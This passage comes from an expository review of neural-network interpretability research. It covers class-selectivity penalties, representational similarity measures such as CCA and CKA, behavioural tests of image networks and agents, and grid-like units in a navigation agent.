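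To test whether the early peak matters, they penalised selectivity in the first three modules, with α at −20. This penalty is heavy. At a mean selectivity of 0.3 it adds 6 to the loss, compared with a total loss of about 6.9 for random guessing among 1,000 classes. Networks penalised from the start did significantly worse than ordinary ones, and longer training (60 epochs) didn't help while the penalty was on. Networks penalised only after the first one to five epochs did almost as well as ordinary ones. The same pattern appeared in ResNets with 18 and 34 layers. With α at −1, the timing made little difference.

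Ranadive and colleagues concluded that class-selective units are critical in early training and that those remaining in the early and middle layers of a trained network are left over from that period. However, when they applied the penalty for only the first four epochs, the network caught up after about 20 epochs, so missing the early peak did no permanent damage. The experiments show that a network needs some training without a heavy penalty, but not that this training must come first. One could test that by applying the penalty throughout training except for a few epochs in the middle.

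It is also unclear what the penalty restricted. Leavitt and Morcos calculated the index separately for each batch of training images. Their Tiny ImageNet batches had 4,096 images, or about 20 per class. Ranadive and colleagues describe batches of 256 images for a dataset with 1,000 classes, so each batch would lack most classes and have only one image from most of the others. If they also calculated the penalty batch by batch, it would mostly have penalized responding more to one image than to another. That is a much broader restriction than a penalty on class selectivity, and it would be less surprising if it interfered with early learning.

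They also compared deleting the most selective units first with deleting units at random, at different points in training. Deleting the most selective units first did more damage early in training than later, most clearly in the third module and hardly at all in the second. But in the first three modules, random deletion did more damage at every epoch, so even early in training the most selective units mattered less than the average unit.

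To explain this, Ranadive and colleagues speculated that a ResNet starts out close to linear, so its late layers can pass on crude class detectors from its early layers almost unchanged. In support, they found that the activity of early and late modules was very similar in the first few epochs and much less so afterwards. Increasing the network's selectivity during the early epochs lowered its accuracy.

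### Altered images

Test accuracy on clean photographs is only one measure of whether selectivity is harmful. In a follow-up, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos used the same penalty to study how robust networks are to altered images.

Lower selectivity improved accuracy on images with natural corruptions, such as blur and noise. With α at −2, ResNet18's average accuracy on corrupted Tiny ImageNet photographs rose from 13.5 to 17 percent, and it improved on all 15 types of corruption. This gain was larger than the 2-point gain on clean images, and the result was similar when Leavitt and Morcos controlled for clean accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 network, lower selectivity helped with 14 of 19 corruption types.

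Lower selectivity made networks less robust to adversarial changes, in which an attacker who knows the network's weights calculates small changes to the pixels that increase the network's error as much as possible. More selective networks generally kept more accuracy as the attack grew stronger, although this pattern was less consistent on CIFAR-10 because strongly promoting selectivity had made those networks very inaccurate. Some networks only seem robust because the attacker's calculation fails on them, but the researchers found that this did not fully explain the result.

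Training for robustness also changed selectivity. Networks trained to withstand adversarial changes became more selective, while those trained with a method that improves robustness to natural corruptions became less selective. This makes it less likely that the earlier results are a quirk of the penalty.

Leavitt and Morcos's explanation is that units in a highly selective network differ more in how easily a change to the image affects them, and each unit also varies more from image to image. In a less selective network, more units respond consistently, so an attacker can exploit more of them. In line with this, adversarial changes altered the early layers of less selective networks along more independent directions. It is less clear why the same property should protect against blur and noise. The penalty also made no difference on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because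 classifiers get them wrong.

*Beyond Interpretability* (2024) tests another kind of disturbance, wrong training labels. It compares image representations whose features each stand for one concept with representations whose features mix several. When some of the labels used for further training were wrong, the single-concept features did better, by up to 11.9 percent. They also overfitted less when there were few training images. These results don't contradict those with the penalty, because concepts are not the same as classes, but they are evidence against a general claim that selectivity is bad for robustness.

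### Transformers

All the experiments with the selectivity penalty used convolutional networks that classify images, and both groups warned that the results might not hold elsewhere. A language model, for example, predicts the next piece of text and has no fixed list of classes. Researchers who wanted to run similar experiments on transformers, the design behind current language models, therefore had to choose a different measure of selectivity, and their conclusions depend heavily on that choice.

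The closest counterpart is a method for discouraging monosemantic neurons, which respond to a single concept. Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, noted that such neurons seem to be rarer and less important in larger language models, and guessed that suppressing them might improve smaller ones. Their score for a neuron's activation z on a given input is

score = (z − mean)² / variance.

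They suppressed the neurons with the highest scores while fine-tuning existing transformers. The average result of the language model BERT on a set of language tasks rose from 79.6 to 80.2, or to 80.5 with tuned settings. Image transformers gained at most 0.3 points on ImageNet.

Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, then trained language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch while penalising the top 2 percent of neurons in two middle layers. They stopped after a tenth of the usual training. Accuracy on three question sets improved by about 2 percent on average when the models saw no worked examples. For the middle-sized model, ordinary dropout did just as well. On one of the three sets, ARC-Challenge, every model scored below the roughly 25 percent expected from guessing, so differences there mean little.

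The score also can't establish that a neuron responds to only one concept. Its average over all inputs is about 1 for every neuron, whatever the neuron responds to, because the average squared distance from the mean is the variance. A high score indicates a rare, extreme activation. This may be a sign of a neuron with one concept, and Wang and colleagues found higher scores in known examples of such neurons. But a neuron that responds strongly to several rare, unrelated things would also get high scores.

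Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They found no consistent relationship between model size and monosemanticity. They then added a penalty meant to encourage monosemanticity while training Llama language models to follow human preferences, and reported better results. They measured monosemanticity in these models by how much the activations for two inputs differ, calculated from the angle between the two lists of activations. Rotating the axes mixes every neuron with the others but leaves these angles unchanged, so the measure can't show whether concepts line up with single neurons. The two groups were probably changing different properties, and it isn't surprising that a later survey, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), calls the question unsettled.

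Two studies of image transformers stay closer to the original experiments. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, tracked selectivity for edge orientation during training. Many units had it early on, and deeper layers later lost it. This resembles the early peak in class selectivity, though orientation selectivity is a different property. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, arranged units on an imaginary grid and penalised differences between the weights of neighbours. The average class selectivity of single units was almost the same without the penalty (0.234) as with it (0.236). To measure the units' influence, they copied the activations of the 16 units most active for a class from an image of that class into the network's processing of another image. In networks trained without the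 penalty, this changed the class's score 1.68 times as much as copying 16 random units did, and in networks trained with it, 2.79 times as much. So a group of units can gain influence while its members become no more selective. The study was small, with three networks per setting, and the penalty lowered accuracy by 1.6 points.

There is also evidence that forcing units to specialise need not harm a network that has enough of them. An early attempt used an activation function that makes the neurons in a layer compete. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this produced more neurons with a clear meaning, but other features survived as weak activations that a later step amplified again. Here too, information moved to where the constraint did not apply.

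In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) used a stricter constraint in a small language model trained on children's stories. Each layer had 8,192 neurons, and only 8 could be active at once. They tested how interpretable the neurons were by having a second language model describe each one from the text that activated it most, then use the description to predict whether other text would activate it. The predictions were right 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. The ordinary model needed only an eighth as many neurons per layer.

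This may explain why promoting selectivity did so much damage in Leavitt and Morcos's networks. The early layers of a standard ResNet18 have 64 feature maps, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so these layers have too few feature maps for each class to have its own. If this shortage is the reason, the damage should be smaller in wider networks.

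## Comparing whole populations of units across networks

Leavitt and Morcos used canonical correlation analysis, or CCA, to check that their penalty had not merely remixed a network's units. Harold Hotelling published the method in 1936, and neuroscientists had already used it to compare models with brain recordings. In 2017 and 2018, researchers at Google Brain and DeepMind used it to study whether two networks that learn the same task also represent their inputs in the same way, which can't be determined by recording and deleting single units.

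### Why units don't line up

The units in a layer have no meaningful order. Swapping two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's output. So there is no reason to expect unit 12 in one network to correspond to unit 12 in another that started from different random weights.

Searching for each unit's best match helps only if both networks divide information among their units in the same way. Suppose one network has two units carrying uncorrelated signals, a and b, with equal variance. The other network has the same signals rotated by 45 degrees:

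u₁ = (a + b)/√2 and u₂ = (a − b)/√2.

Ignoring sign, units a and b in one network each have a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with both u₁ and u₂ in the other. Matching units one to one therefore makes the two layers look only moderately alike. But (u₁ + u₂)/√2 equals a and (u₁ − u₂)/√2 equals b, so the layers hold the same information, and the next layer can use either version equally well.

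A study by Yixuan Li and others, cited in a 2018 review by Barrett and colleagues, found that trained networks with different starting weights had overlapping sets of directions even where their individual units differed.

### Canonical correlation analysis

CCA finds the weighted sums that match. The researcher runs the same images through both networks and records each unit's activation for every image, minus the unit's mean. The method then chooses one set of weights for each layer, w and s, to make the two weighted sums correlate as strongly as possible:

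ρ₁ = the maximum over w and s of corr(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + …).

Here the x's are the activations in one layer and the y's those in the other. The next pair of sums has the highest correlation, ρ₂, possible while keeping each new sum uncorrelated with the earlier one from its own layer. This continues until the smaller layer has no directions left.

In practice, a program gets all the correlations at once. It mixes and rescales each layer's signals until they are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, and then tabulates the correlations between the two sets. In the example, the signals are already uncorrelated with equal variance, so the table is simply

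| | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| b | 0.71 | −0.71 |

The values ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the table's singular values, which measure how much the table, treated as a matrix, stretches space. This table rotates and reflects without stretching, so both values are 1. The usual overall score is the mean of the ρ's, which is also 1 here. No reversible mixing or rescaling of either layer can change this score.

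### SVCCA

The mean can mislead because it counts every direction equally, including directions that carry only noise. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) give the example of a layer whose 50 directions match 50 of the 200 in a second layer. The mean is the same whether the second layer's other 150 directions are noise or useful information, but the small layer is a good summary of the large one only if they are noise.

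To address this, they first used singular value decomposition to find the directions in which each layer's activity varies most. They kept enough of these directions to account for 99 percent of the variance, then compared the layers by applying CCA to them.

They then trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights and looked for the directions the two shared. When they restricted a fully connected layer of 512 units to the top 25 of these directions, the network was nearly as accurate as before. When they kept random units or the most active ones instead, the network needed far more of them to reach the same accuracy. Ten output units can use at most ten directions of the layer just before them, so a small number is not very surprising near the output. The more informative result is that the directions did not line up with units. Even the 100 units that corresponded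 most closely to the top 20 directions gave lower accuracy than those directions, which suggests that each direction was spread over at least five units on average.

The method can also compare one network with itself at different points in training. Raghu and colleagues found that the layers nearest the input settled into their final form first. They therefore tried to stop updating those layers partway through training, which reduced the computation needed and, in their tests, slightly improved accuracy on new images.

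### Projection weighting

A fixed cut-off still gives equal weight to every direction it keeps. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) replaced the plain mean with a weighted mean. Morcos was then at DeepMind, and Raghu and Bengio were at Google Brain.

The researchers had noticed that many directions in a layer kept changing long after the network's performance had levelled off. They compared the 100 directions that had settled most by the middle of training with the 100 that had settled least. The settled ones stayed stable afterwards, while the others soon stopped resembling their earlier forms. The researchers concluded that the unstable directions were probably noise that the network did not need.

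Their weights depend on how much of the layer's activity each direction accounts for:

weight of direction i = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, zⱼ⟩|

distance = 1 − Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ.

In the first formula, zⱼ is the list of unit j's activations across the images, and hᵢ is the corresponding list for the i-th weighted sum, scaled to length 1. The brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, so the weight is large if many units vary strongly along the direction hᵢ. The αᵢ are the same weights rescaled to add up to 1. For example, if two layers share one direction perfectly (ρ = 1) and another poorly (ρ = 0.2), and the first direction has nine times the weight of the second, the plain mean gives a similarity of 0.6 and the weighted mean gives 0.92.

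In simulated layers of 200 units with a known amount of shared signal, the plain mean underestimated similarity more as the share of noise grew. SVCCA did better, and projection weighting did best. But the noise was set weaker than the signal, which favours a method that gives little weight to weak directions. Projection weighting also takes its weights from only one of the two layers, so the measured distance can depend on which layer is used.

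### Memorising networks, wide networks and learning rates

Morcos and colleagues first compared five networks that learned to generalise from correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images with five that memorised random labels. All five memorising networks were trained on the same random labels, so they gave nearly the same answers to the training images. In the early layers, the memorising networks were as similar to one another as the generalising networks were, presumably because any network needs features such as edge detectors. In later layers, the generalising networks were considerably more alike than the memorising ones, which resembled one another no more than they resembled a generalising network.

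This result goes beyond the deletion experiments, which had shown only that memorising networks are more fragile. Networks can evidently memorise a set of arbitrary labels in many unrelated ways. Correct labels allow fewer solutions, but still more than one, since even the generalising networks differed considerably in their later layers.

The group then varied width, training five networks at each of 13 sizes, from a quarter to seven times the usual number of feature maps. Wider networks were more similar to one another. Groups with smaller CCA distances also had higher test accuracy (a correlation of −0.96), and the researchers suggested that distance might predict accuracy without a separate set of test images. But both quantities changed with width, and any measure that changes steadily with width would correlate strongly with accuracy here. The correlation doesn't show that distance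 could identify the more accurate of two networks of the same size.

Finally, they compared the eighth layers of 200 networks that differed in starting weights and learning rate. The networks fell into five clusters, which matched the clusters from the earlier deletion experiments almost perfectly. The agreement between two such different measurements is reassuring, but the clusters also corresponded to learning rate, which here too could be a common cause.

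### A shared programme with neuroscience

The review by Barrett, Morcos and colleagues presents these comparisons as the last part of a programme for studying brains and artificial networks with the same tools. The programme starts with receptive fields and ablation, which deal with single units. Researchers then use dimensionality reduction to find a few directions that account for most of a population's activity, and compare networks to test whether two populations share such directions.

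A 2014 experiment by Sadtler and colleagues is the review's best evidence that low-dimensional structure is not just a by-product of correlated data. Animals controlled a device through electrodes in their brains. When the experimenters changed how the device translated neural activity into movement, the animals could learn the new translation only if it used patterns within the population's existing low-dimensional structure.

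The review cites a comparison of networks and brains by Daniel Yamins and colleagues. They predicted the responses of recorded neurons from weighted sums of a network's units, and found that intermediate layers best predicted V4, an intermediate visual area, while the top layers best predicted IT, a later one.

The paper describes three obstacles to applying analyses of artificial networks to brains. First, experimenters have full access to an artificial network but only sparse, noisy and changing recordings from a brain. Second, the two kinds of network learn by different mechanisms and face different constraints, such as the brain's need to save energy. Third, full access had not been enough to explain what artificial networks learn, so better recordings alone are unlikely to explain brains. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) avoids the first obstacle better than most methods because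 it needs only recordings, and the paper suggests using it to compare brain areas, animals, or the same neurons over time.

### Kornblith's objection and CKA

In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues at Google Brain argued that CCA disregards too much. They proved that a score that, like CCA, is unaffected by every reversible linear mixing of units becomes useless if a layer has as many independent units as there are images. Some weighted sum of the units can then reproduce any list of values across the images, so every such layer matches every other.

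Convolutional layers can easily be this large. The first layer of DeepMind's CIFAR-10 network has 64 feature maps of 32 by 32 positions, or 65,536 values per image, which is more than the 50,000 images in the training set. The comparisons of memorising and generalising networks did not have this problem because the researchers averaged each map over its positions.

The deeper objection to CCA is that it ignores the scale of each direction. It gives the same score to two networks that match only in their highest-variance directions as to two that match only in weak ones. Scale matters because gradient descent, the usual training method, learns faster along high-variance directions, and networks with different starting weights tend to agree on their highest-variance directions. Kornblith's group therefore wanted a score that stays the same when a layer is rotated but changes when some of its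 directions are stretched.

Their alternative, centred kernel alignment or CKA, starts from pairs of images. For each network, it tabulates how similar the layer's activity is for every pair, and then compares the two tables. Neuroscientists do much the same in representational similarity analysis. In its simplest form, the score is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

X and Y are the two layers' activation matrices, with one row per image, one column per unit and each unit's mean subtracted. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every unit in one layer and every unit in the other, and the denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1.

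CKA and CCA are both 1 for the layers rotated by 45 degrees. If the second layer instead has signals a and 3b, CCA is still 1, but CKA is (1 + 9)/(√2 × √82), or about 0.78, when a and b each have a variance of 1.

As a test, Kornblith's group trained ten copies of a convolutional network from different starting weights. For each layer in one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the one at the same depth.

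| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| SVCCA | 9.9% or 15.1%, depending on how it averages |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% |

With about ten layers to choose from, guessing would be right around 10 percent of the time. This is a serious failure for the CCA methods, but it doesn't overturn the 2018 results, which compared the same layer across networks. Using CKA, Kornblith and colleagues also found that wider networks are more alike, so that result doesn't depend on the choice of measure. In transformers, whose layers all have the same width, every measure did clearly better than chance.

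CKA also has weaknesses. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), includes evidence that moving a single data point far from the others can push CKA almost to zero, because that point then dominates the variance. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) checked whether distances between layers track differences in what a simple classifier can read from them. CKA did better than projection-weighted CCA on language tasks, but it too failed one of the paper's intuitive tests, on sensitivity to a layer's principal components.

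The choice of images also affects how similar two networks appear. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that how well similarities between models on one dataset carry over to another depends mainly on what the models were trained to do, and less on their architecture or size.

### When variance is a poor guide to importance

Projection weighting and CKA both give more weight to directions with more variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), all at Google DeepMind, tested whether variance reflects how much a network uses a piece of information. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, they trained small networks to report two facts about a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy fact was the value of a single entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was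 odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new lists, using a separate output for each.

The two facts therefore mattered equally to the task, but the layer before the output represented one much more strongly than the other. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper aimed at neuroscientists, reports that the easy fact accounted for over 50 percent of the variance and the hard one for about 5 percent. If two networks each represent the facts along one shared direction with these shares, the easy fact adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the numerator of CKA and the hard one adds only 0.05² = 0.0025, so losing the hard fact altogether would barely change the score.

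Using representational similarity analysis, Lampinen and colleagues found that two networks trained on the same hard problems could look less similar to each other than to a network that solved only easy ones. This is partly because networks learn easy features earlier, and the imbalance between easy and hard features shrank when the researchers taught the hard feature first. Networks can also compute a hard feature in more ways, so two networks may reach the same answer through different intermediate steps.

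The bias affects recordings of single units too. Even the units that carried information about the hard fact usually varied more with the easy one. An experimenter who labelled each unit by its strongest response would call them "easy" units and miss that they also carried information about the hard fact.

The size and direction of the bias are hard to predict. In one image experiment, ResNets represented shape more strongly than colour, even though colour was easier to learn. Ignoring variance wouldn't solve the problem, because many low-variance directions are noise.

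### The same function with different representations

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out mathematically how loosely a network's internal activity is tied to its output. They studied linear networks with one hidden layer, whose output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ gives the same output for every input, but the hidden activity changes from W₁x to QW₁x. Changing W₂ alone changes the output but not the hidden activity.

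They demonstrated this freedom in an ordinary network with 1,024 hidden units, trained on MNIST. They adjusted its weights until the hidden activity for 1,024 training images, displayed as a picture, looked like two elephants. The network still assigned every image in the training set to the same class as before.

Trained networks resemble each other to some degree, even though almost any representation will do. In the simplified networks, requiring robustness to noise in the weights forced this resemblance, while requiring good performance on new data or robustness to noisy inputs did not. For example, a network with one hidden unit can compute 6x with weights of 2 and 3, or of 0.5 and 12. Small random errors in the weights increase the expected squared error roughly in proportion to w₁² + w₂², which is 13 for the first pair and about 144 for the second. The minimum is 12, with both weights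 at √6. Favouring solutions that minimise this sum fixes how similar the representations of different inputs are to each other, so two networks' representations can differ only by rotations and reflections.

Generalising networks may have been more alike in the 2018 study because of something that training encourages, such as small weights, and not because of generalisation itself. A network could also generalise well with a very different representation, which is another reason to be cautious about predicting accuracy from CCA distance.

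Klabunde and colleagues note that if two networks give different answers, and their final layers can't account for the difference, then their representations must differ somewhere. But similar representations don't guarantee similar answers, and networks can also give similar answers using different representations. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) cautions that even within one network, a high CKA between successive layers shows that they preserve similar geometry but doesn't show that the later layer merely copies the earlier one.

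Experimenters can test function more directly by intervening. When Lampinen's group pushed a network's activity along the direction for the hard fact, its answers about that fact flipped, while its answers about the easy one flipped only when the push was extremely large. The group had to know which fact to look for. Model stitching instead joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained connection and measures how well the combination performs. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that CKA can differ considerably from the results of such tests. Successful stitching shows that the second network can use the first one's representation, but the trained connection may use information that the first network's own later layers never used.

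## Studying agents with the methods of animal experiments

Psychologists usually can't look inside the minds they study, so they infer what they can from behaviour. DeepMind researchers applied this approach to image networks in 2017 and to agents in 2018. An agent is a program that acts in an environment, usually simulated, and typically learns from rewards. In the best-known study, researchers also recorded from an agent's units and silenced some of them, much as physiologists do with neurons in rats.

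### Shape or colour

Children who learn a new word for an object tend to apply it to other things of the same shape, even if the colour or size differs. Psychologists call this the shape bias. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ritter, Barrett and colleagues looked for it in Inception, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet.

Each trial used three photographs: a probe object, an object with the same shape but a different colour, and one with the same colour but a different shape. In one trial, the probe was a silver tuning fork and the alternatives were a black tuning fork and a silver guitar capo. The researchers recorded activity in the last layer before the output for all three photographs, and gave the probe the label of the alternative whose activity was more similar. The shape bias is the share of trials in which the probe received the shape match's label,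 so 0.5 means no preference.

Inception scored 0.68 on 50 triples from a laboratory that studies children, and 0.97 on 30 triples that the team assembled from an image search. A second network, trained to label new objects after seeing one example, took its input from Inception and scored 0.70 and 1.00. The second network seems to have inherited the bias from Inception, and the bias didn't change during training.

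The more surprising result came from 15 copies of Inception that differed only in their random starting weights. They were almost equally accurate, but their shape bias on the laboratory photographs had a mean of 0.63 and a standard deviation of 0.049. Ritter and colleagues called this variation large, though it amounts to two or three answers on 50 triples, which showed only ten sets of objects, each on five backgrounds. The copies did answer differently, but their ranking might have changed with other objects.

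The result also depends on which features are compared, since a network can prefer shape to colour and still prefer texture to shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) tested networks on images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, which standard networks mostly labelled "elephant".

Ritter's group acknowledged that behavioural tests often reveal little about mechanism, and suggested deleting units to find what produces the bias. The tests did show that networks with the same accuracy can respond differently to new objects. This matters when using a network for a task such as sorting fruit, where colour is often more important than shape.

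### Psychlab

Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2018) built Psychlab, a virtual laboratory in which an agent stands in front of a simulated computer screen and responds by looking at part of it. People can do the same tasks with a mouse. They compared UNREAL, one of DeepMind's strongest agents at the time, with a single human observer, who was also one of the authors.

| Task | UNREAL compared with the human |
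|---|---|
| Finding the gap in a small letter C | worse, even when both saw 84 by 84 pixels |
| Detecting circular patterns among dots | about the same |
| Finding a target among other items | equally accurate, different response times |
| Judging the direction of moving dots | at chance |
| Noticing a change after a delay | at chance |
| Tracking several moving objects | at chance |

The search task shows how behaviour can sometimes rule out a mechanism. When a combination of features, such as colour and shape, defines the target, people take longer the more items there are, which suggests that they check items in turn. UNREAL's response time did not depend on the number of items, as one would expect of a convolutional network, which processes the whole image at once. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference between UNREAL and people.

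The failures are harder to interpret. UNREAL failed all three tasks that require combining information over time, even though it had a form of memory. Leibo and colleagues pointed out that experimenters train monkeys on the moving-dots task through a series of easier steps, and that an agent might need the same. A score at chance therefore shows that the agent did not learn the task from this training, but not whether it could learn it with different training.

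The study also led to a practical improvement. UNREAL learned to point at large targets faster than at small ones. When a small target was worth two points and a larger lure was worth one, it tended to choose the lure. The team proposed that larger objects produce larger updates to a convolutional filter's weights, because the updates add up over the object's whole area. They therefore gave the agent a simple fovea, which keeps more pixels from the centre of the view than from the edges. Its scores rose on all eight levels of a laser-tag game. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the fovea started from an image with twice the resolution in each direction, which also gave the agent finer detail at the centre.

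### Grid cells and path integration

Path integration means keeping track of one's position from one's own movements:

new position = old position + velocity × time.

During path integration, each step adds a small error, so the estimate of position gets worse over a long journey without landmarks. In mammals, path integration depends partly on the medial entorhinal cortex, an area next to the hippocampus, according to lesion studies cited in *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* (2025).

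In 2005, researchers recording from the medial entorhinal cortex of rats discovered grid cells. A place cell in the hippocampus typically fires at one or two spots in a small enclosure, while a grid cell fires at many spots, which form a pattern of equilateral triangles across the floor. Grid cells come in groups called modules. Cells in the same module share a pattern that is shifted from cell to cell, and the spacing differs between modules. Many neuroscientists think these cells are the brain's path integrator, though *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map* mentions reasons to think the process is more distributed.

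Repeating codes can represent position well when several with different spacings are combined. Suppose an animal moves along a line, and two modules repeat every 3 and every 5 metres. At 7 metres, its code is 1 and 2, the remainders after dividing by 3 and 5. The same pair doesn't recur until 22 metres. If the goal is at 11 metres, its code is 2 and 1. Subtracting the current code from the goal code gives 1 in the first module and −1 in the second, which is equivalent to 4 because that module repeats every 5 metres. The only distance below 15 metres with remainders 1 and 4 is 4, so the goal is 4 metres ahead. Theorists had proposed that animals use grid cells in this way to head straight for a remembered place.

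### Grid-like units in a DeepMind agent

Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, first trained a network to do path integration without acting. The network received the speed and turning of a simulated rat in a square arena 2.2 metres wide, and had to predict the activity of simulated place cells and of cells that signal head direction. It was recurrent, so its activity at one step fed into the next. A layer of 512 units sat between the recurrent layer and the output, and dropout silenced half of these units at random at every step. After 15 seconds, the trained network's position error averaged 16 centimetres, compared with 91 for an untrained network.

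The researchers then mapped where in the arena each of the 512 units was active, and scored the maps with a measure from physiology. They compared each map with shifted copies of itself, which shows how regularly the pattern repeats, and rotated a ring of the result. A triangular grid matches itself after a turn of 60 degrees but not after 30, so

gridness = min(r₆₀, r₁₂₀) − max(r₃₀, r₉₀, r₁₅₀),

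where r₆₀ is the correlation between the ring and a copy turned by 60 degrees. If the lowest correlation at 60 and 120 degrees is 0.6 and the highest at the other angles is 0.1, the gridness is 0.5.

To set a threshold, the team moved the active patches in each map to random positions and scored the shuffled maps. Only 5 percent scored above 0.37, which became the threshold. About 26 of the 512 units would be expected to pass by chance, but 129 passed. The share was similar in 100 retrained networks (23 percent on average). No grid-like units appeared without dropout or a similar constraint.

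Banino and colleagues then made this network part of an agent that had to find a hidden goal in a small arena. Each time the agent reached the goal, it earned 10 points and reappeared somewhere else. A second network chose the agent's movements using the current activity of the grid network's units (now 256) and a stored copy of their activity from when the agent was last at the goal, called the goal grid code. When the researchers replaced this code with the activity from another place, the agent went straight there and circled, although there was no goal, showing that the code as a whole was enough to set the agent's destination.

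### Silencing the grid-like units

To test the grid-like units specifically, the team silenced 64 units, a quarter of the goal grid code, and ran the agent for 100 episodes of 90 seconds in each condition.

| Units silenced | Average score |
|---|---|
| The 64 most grid-like | 126.1 |
| 64 chosen at random | 152.5 |
| 64 with patchy activity that were not grid-like | 151.7 |

The agent reached the goal between two and three fewer times per episode when the most grid-like units were silenced than when others were. Silencing them also made the distance to the goal harder to decode from the second network's activity, with a correlation between decoded and true distance of 0.38, compared with 0.45 after the random lesion. The patchy units are a particularly good control because, like the grid-like units, they were active in several separate places, and they differed mainly in how regularly those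 places were arranged.

The effect is modest, as the first two scores differ by 0.38 times the typical spread between episodes. Banino and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.42, but the standard formula, with 100 episodes per condition, gives roughly 0.10 to 0.66. The wider interval excludes zero but leaves the size of the effect very uncertain. All the episodes came from a single agent, the best performer, so they don't show how much the result would vary between agents.

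Both controls also differed from the main lesion in sparing units that strongly signal direction, to preserve information the agent needs. For the main lesion, the researchers chose the 64 most grid-like units without considering whether they signalled direction. In the first network, 11 percent of the grid-like units also did so. If the agent had similar units, losing them may have caused some of the extra damage.

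The study doesn't report a score for this agent with its goal code intact, so it is also unclear how much damage any of the lesions did. Other versions of the agent averaged 289 with a complete goal code and 123 when trained without one. If the lesioned agent was comparable, losing any quarter of the code lowered its score most of the way to that of an agent trained without one, and losing the grid-like quarter lowered it almost all the way. But the comparison is rough because this agent was trained differently. The researchers repeatedly silenced a random 20 percent of its goal code during training so that it would not collapse when lesioned. They suggested that this explains why the difference between the lesions was relatively small, and pointed out that laboratory animals get no such preparation.

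### Are they really grid cells?

The units in the study may not be truly grid-like. In their review, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) call them "somewhat griddy" and cite a concern that they are no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. Smoothed noise has blobs of similar size, spaced fairly evenly, and some of these will form triangles by chance. Shuffled maps can put active patches right next to each other, so they may be too easy a comparison.

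Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) made a broader criticism in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. They trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration with a wide range of settings. Most learned the task, but only about a tenth developed grid-like units. Learning to path integrate is therefore not enough to produce grid-like units, and whether they appear depends heavily on the modeller's other choices.

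The most disputed choice is the shape of the simulated place cells that the network has to predict. Ben Sorscher and colleagues, whose networks produced much clearer grids than DeepMind's, used place cells with a central peak surrounded by a dip. One gets this shape by subtracting a wide bell curve from a narrow one. If the curves have widths σ₁ and σ₂ and the same total, the strength of a pattern with spatial frequency k is

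strength(k) = exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − exp(−σ₂²k²/2).

This is zero at k = 0, rises to a peak and falls again, so the target emphasises patterns of one particular wavelength. With widths of 12 and 24 centimetres, the peak is at a wavelength of about 78 centimetres, and doubling both widths doubles that wavelength. A single bell curve has no such peak, because its strength is greatest at k = 0. The modeller's choice of place cells therefore in effect sets the spacing of the grid.

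Sorscher's group published a rebuttal, and Schaeffer's group answered it twice. Dorrell and Whittington don't think the need for careful tuning is a decisive objection, since a brain could have the right settings. They give more weight to the objection about the shape of the place cells' responses, because real place cells fit a plain bell curve better. That objection applies less directly to DeepMind's network, which used plain bell curves. For that network, the sensitivity to dropout is clearer evidence that the task alone did not produce the units.

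Newer models have made the dispute partly outdated. Schaeffer and others later obtained several modules of aligned grid cells by combining path integration with other training objectives. The review concludes that networks reliably develop grid cells if they have to path integrate, represent position precisely and keep their activity low and non-negative. Its authors have a stake in this conclusion, since one of the two models they credit with producing several modules is their own. DeepMind's researchers had made a narrower claim, saying that their experiments were not designed to show how grid cells develop in the brain, partly because the training algorithm is not biologically realistic.

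### Toroidal cells

Even clear grid cells may not do the path integration. Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, studied a version of Sorscher's network with 4,096 recurrent units, trained in three simulated environments. (The full title refers to "virtual agents", but the network only estimates its position along a given path and doesn't choose where to go.)

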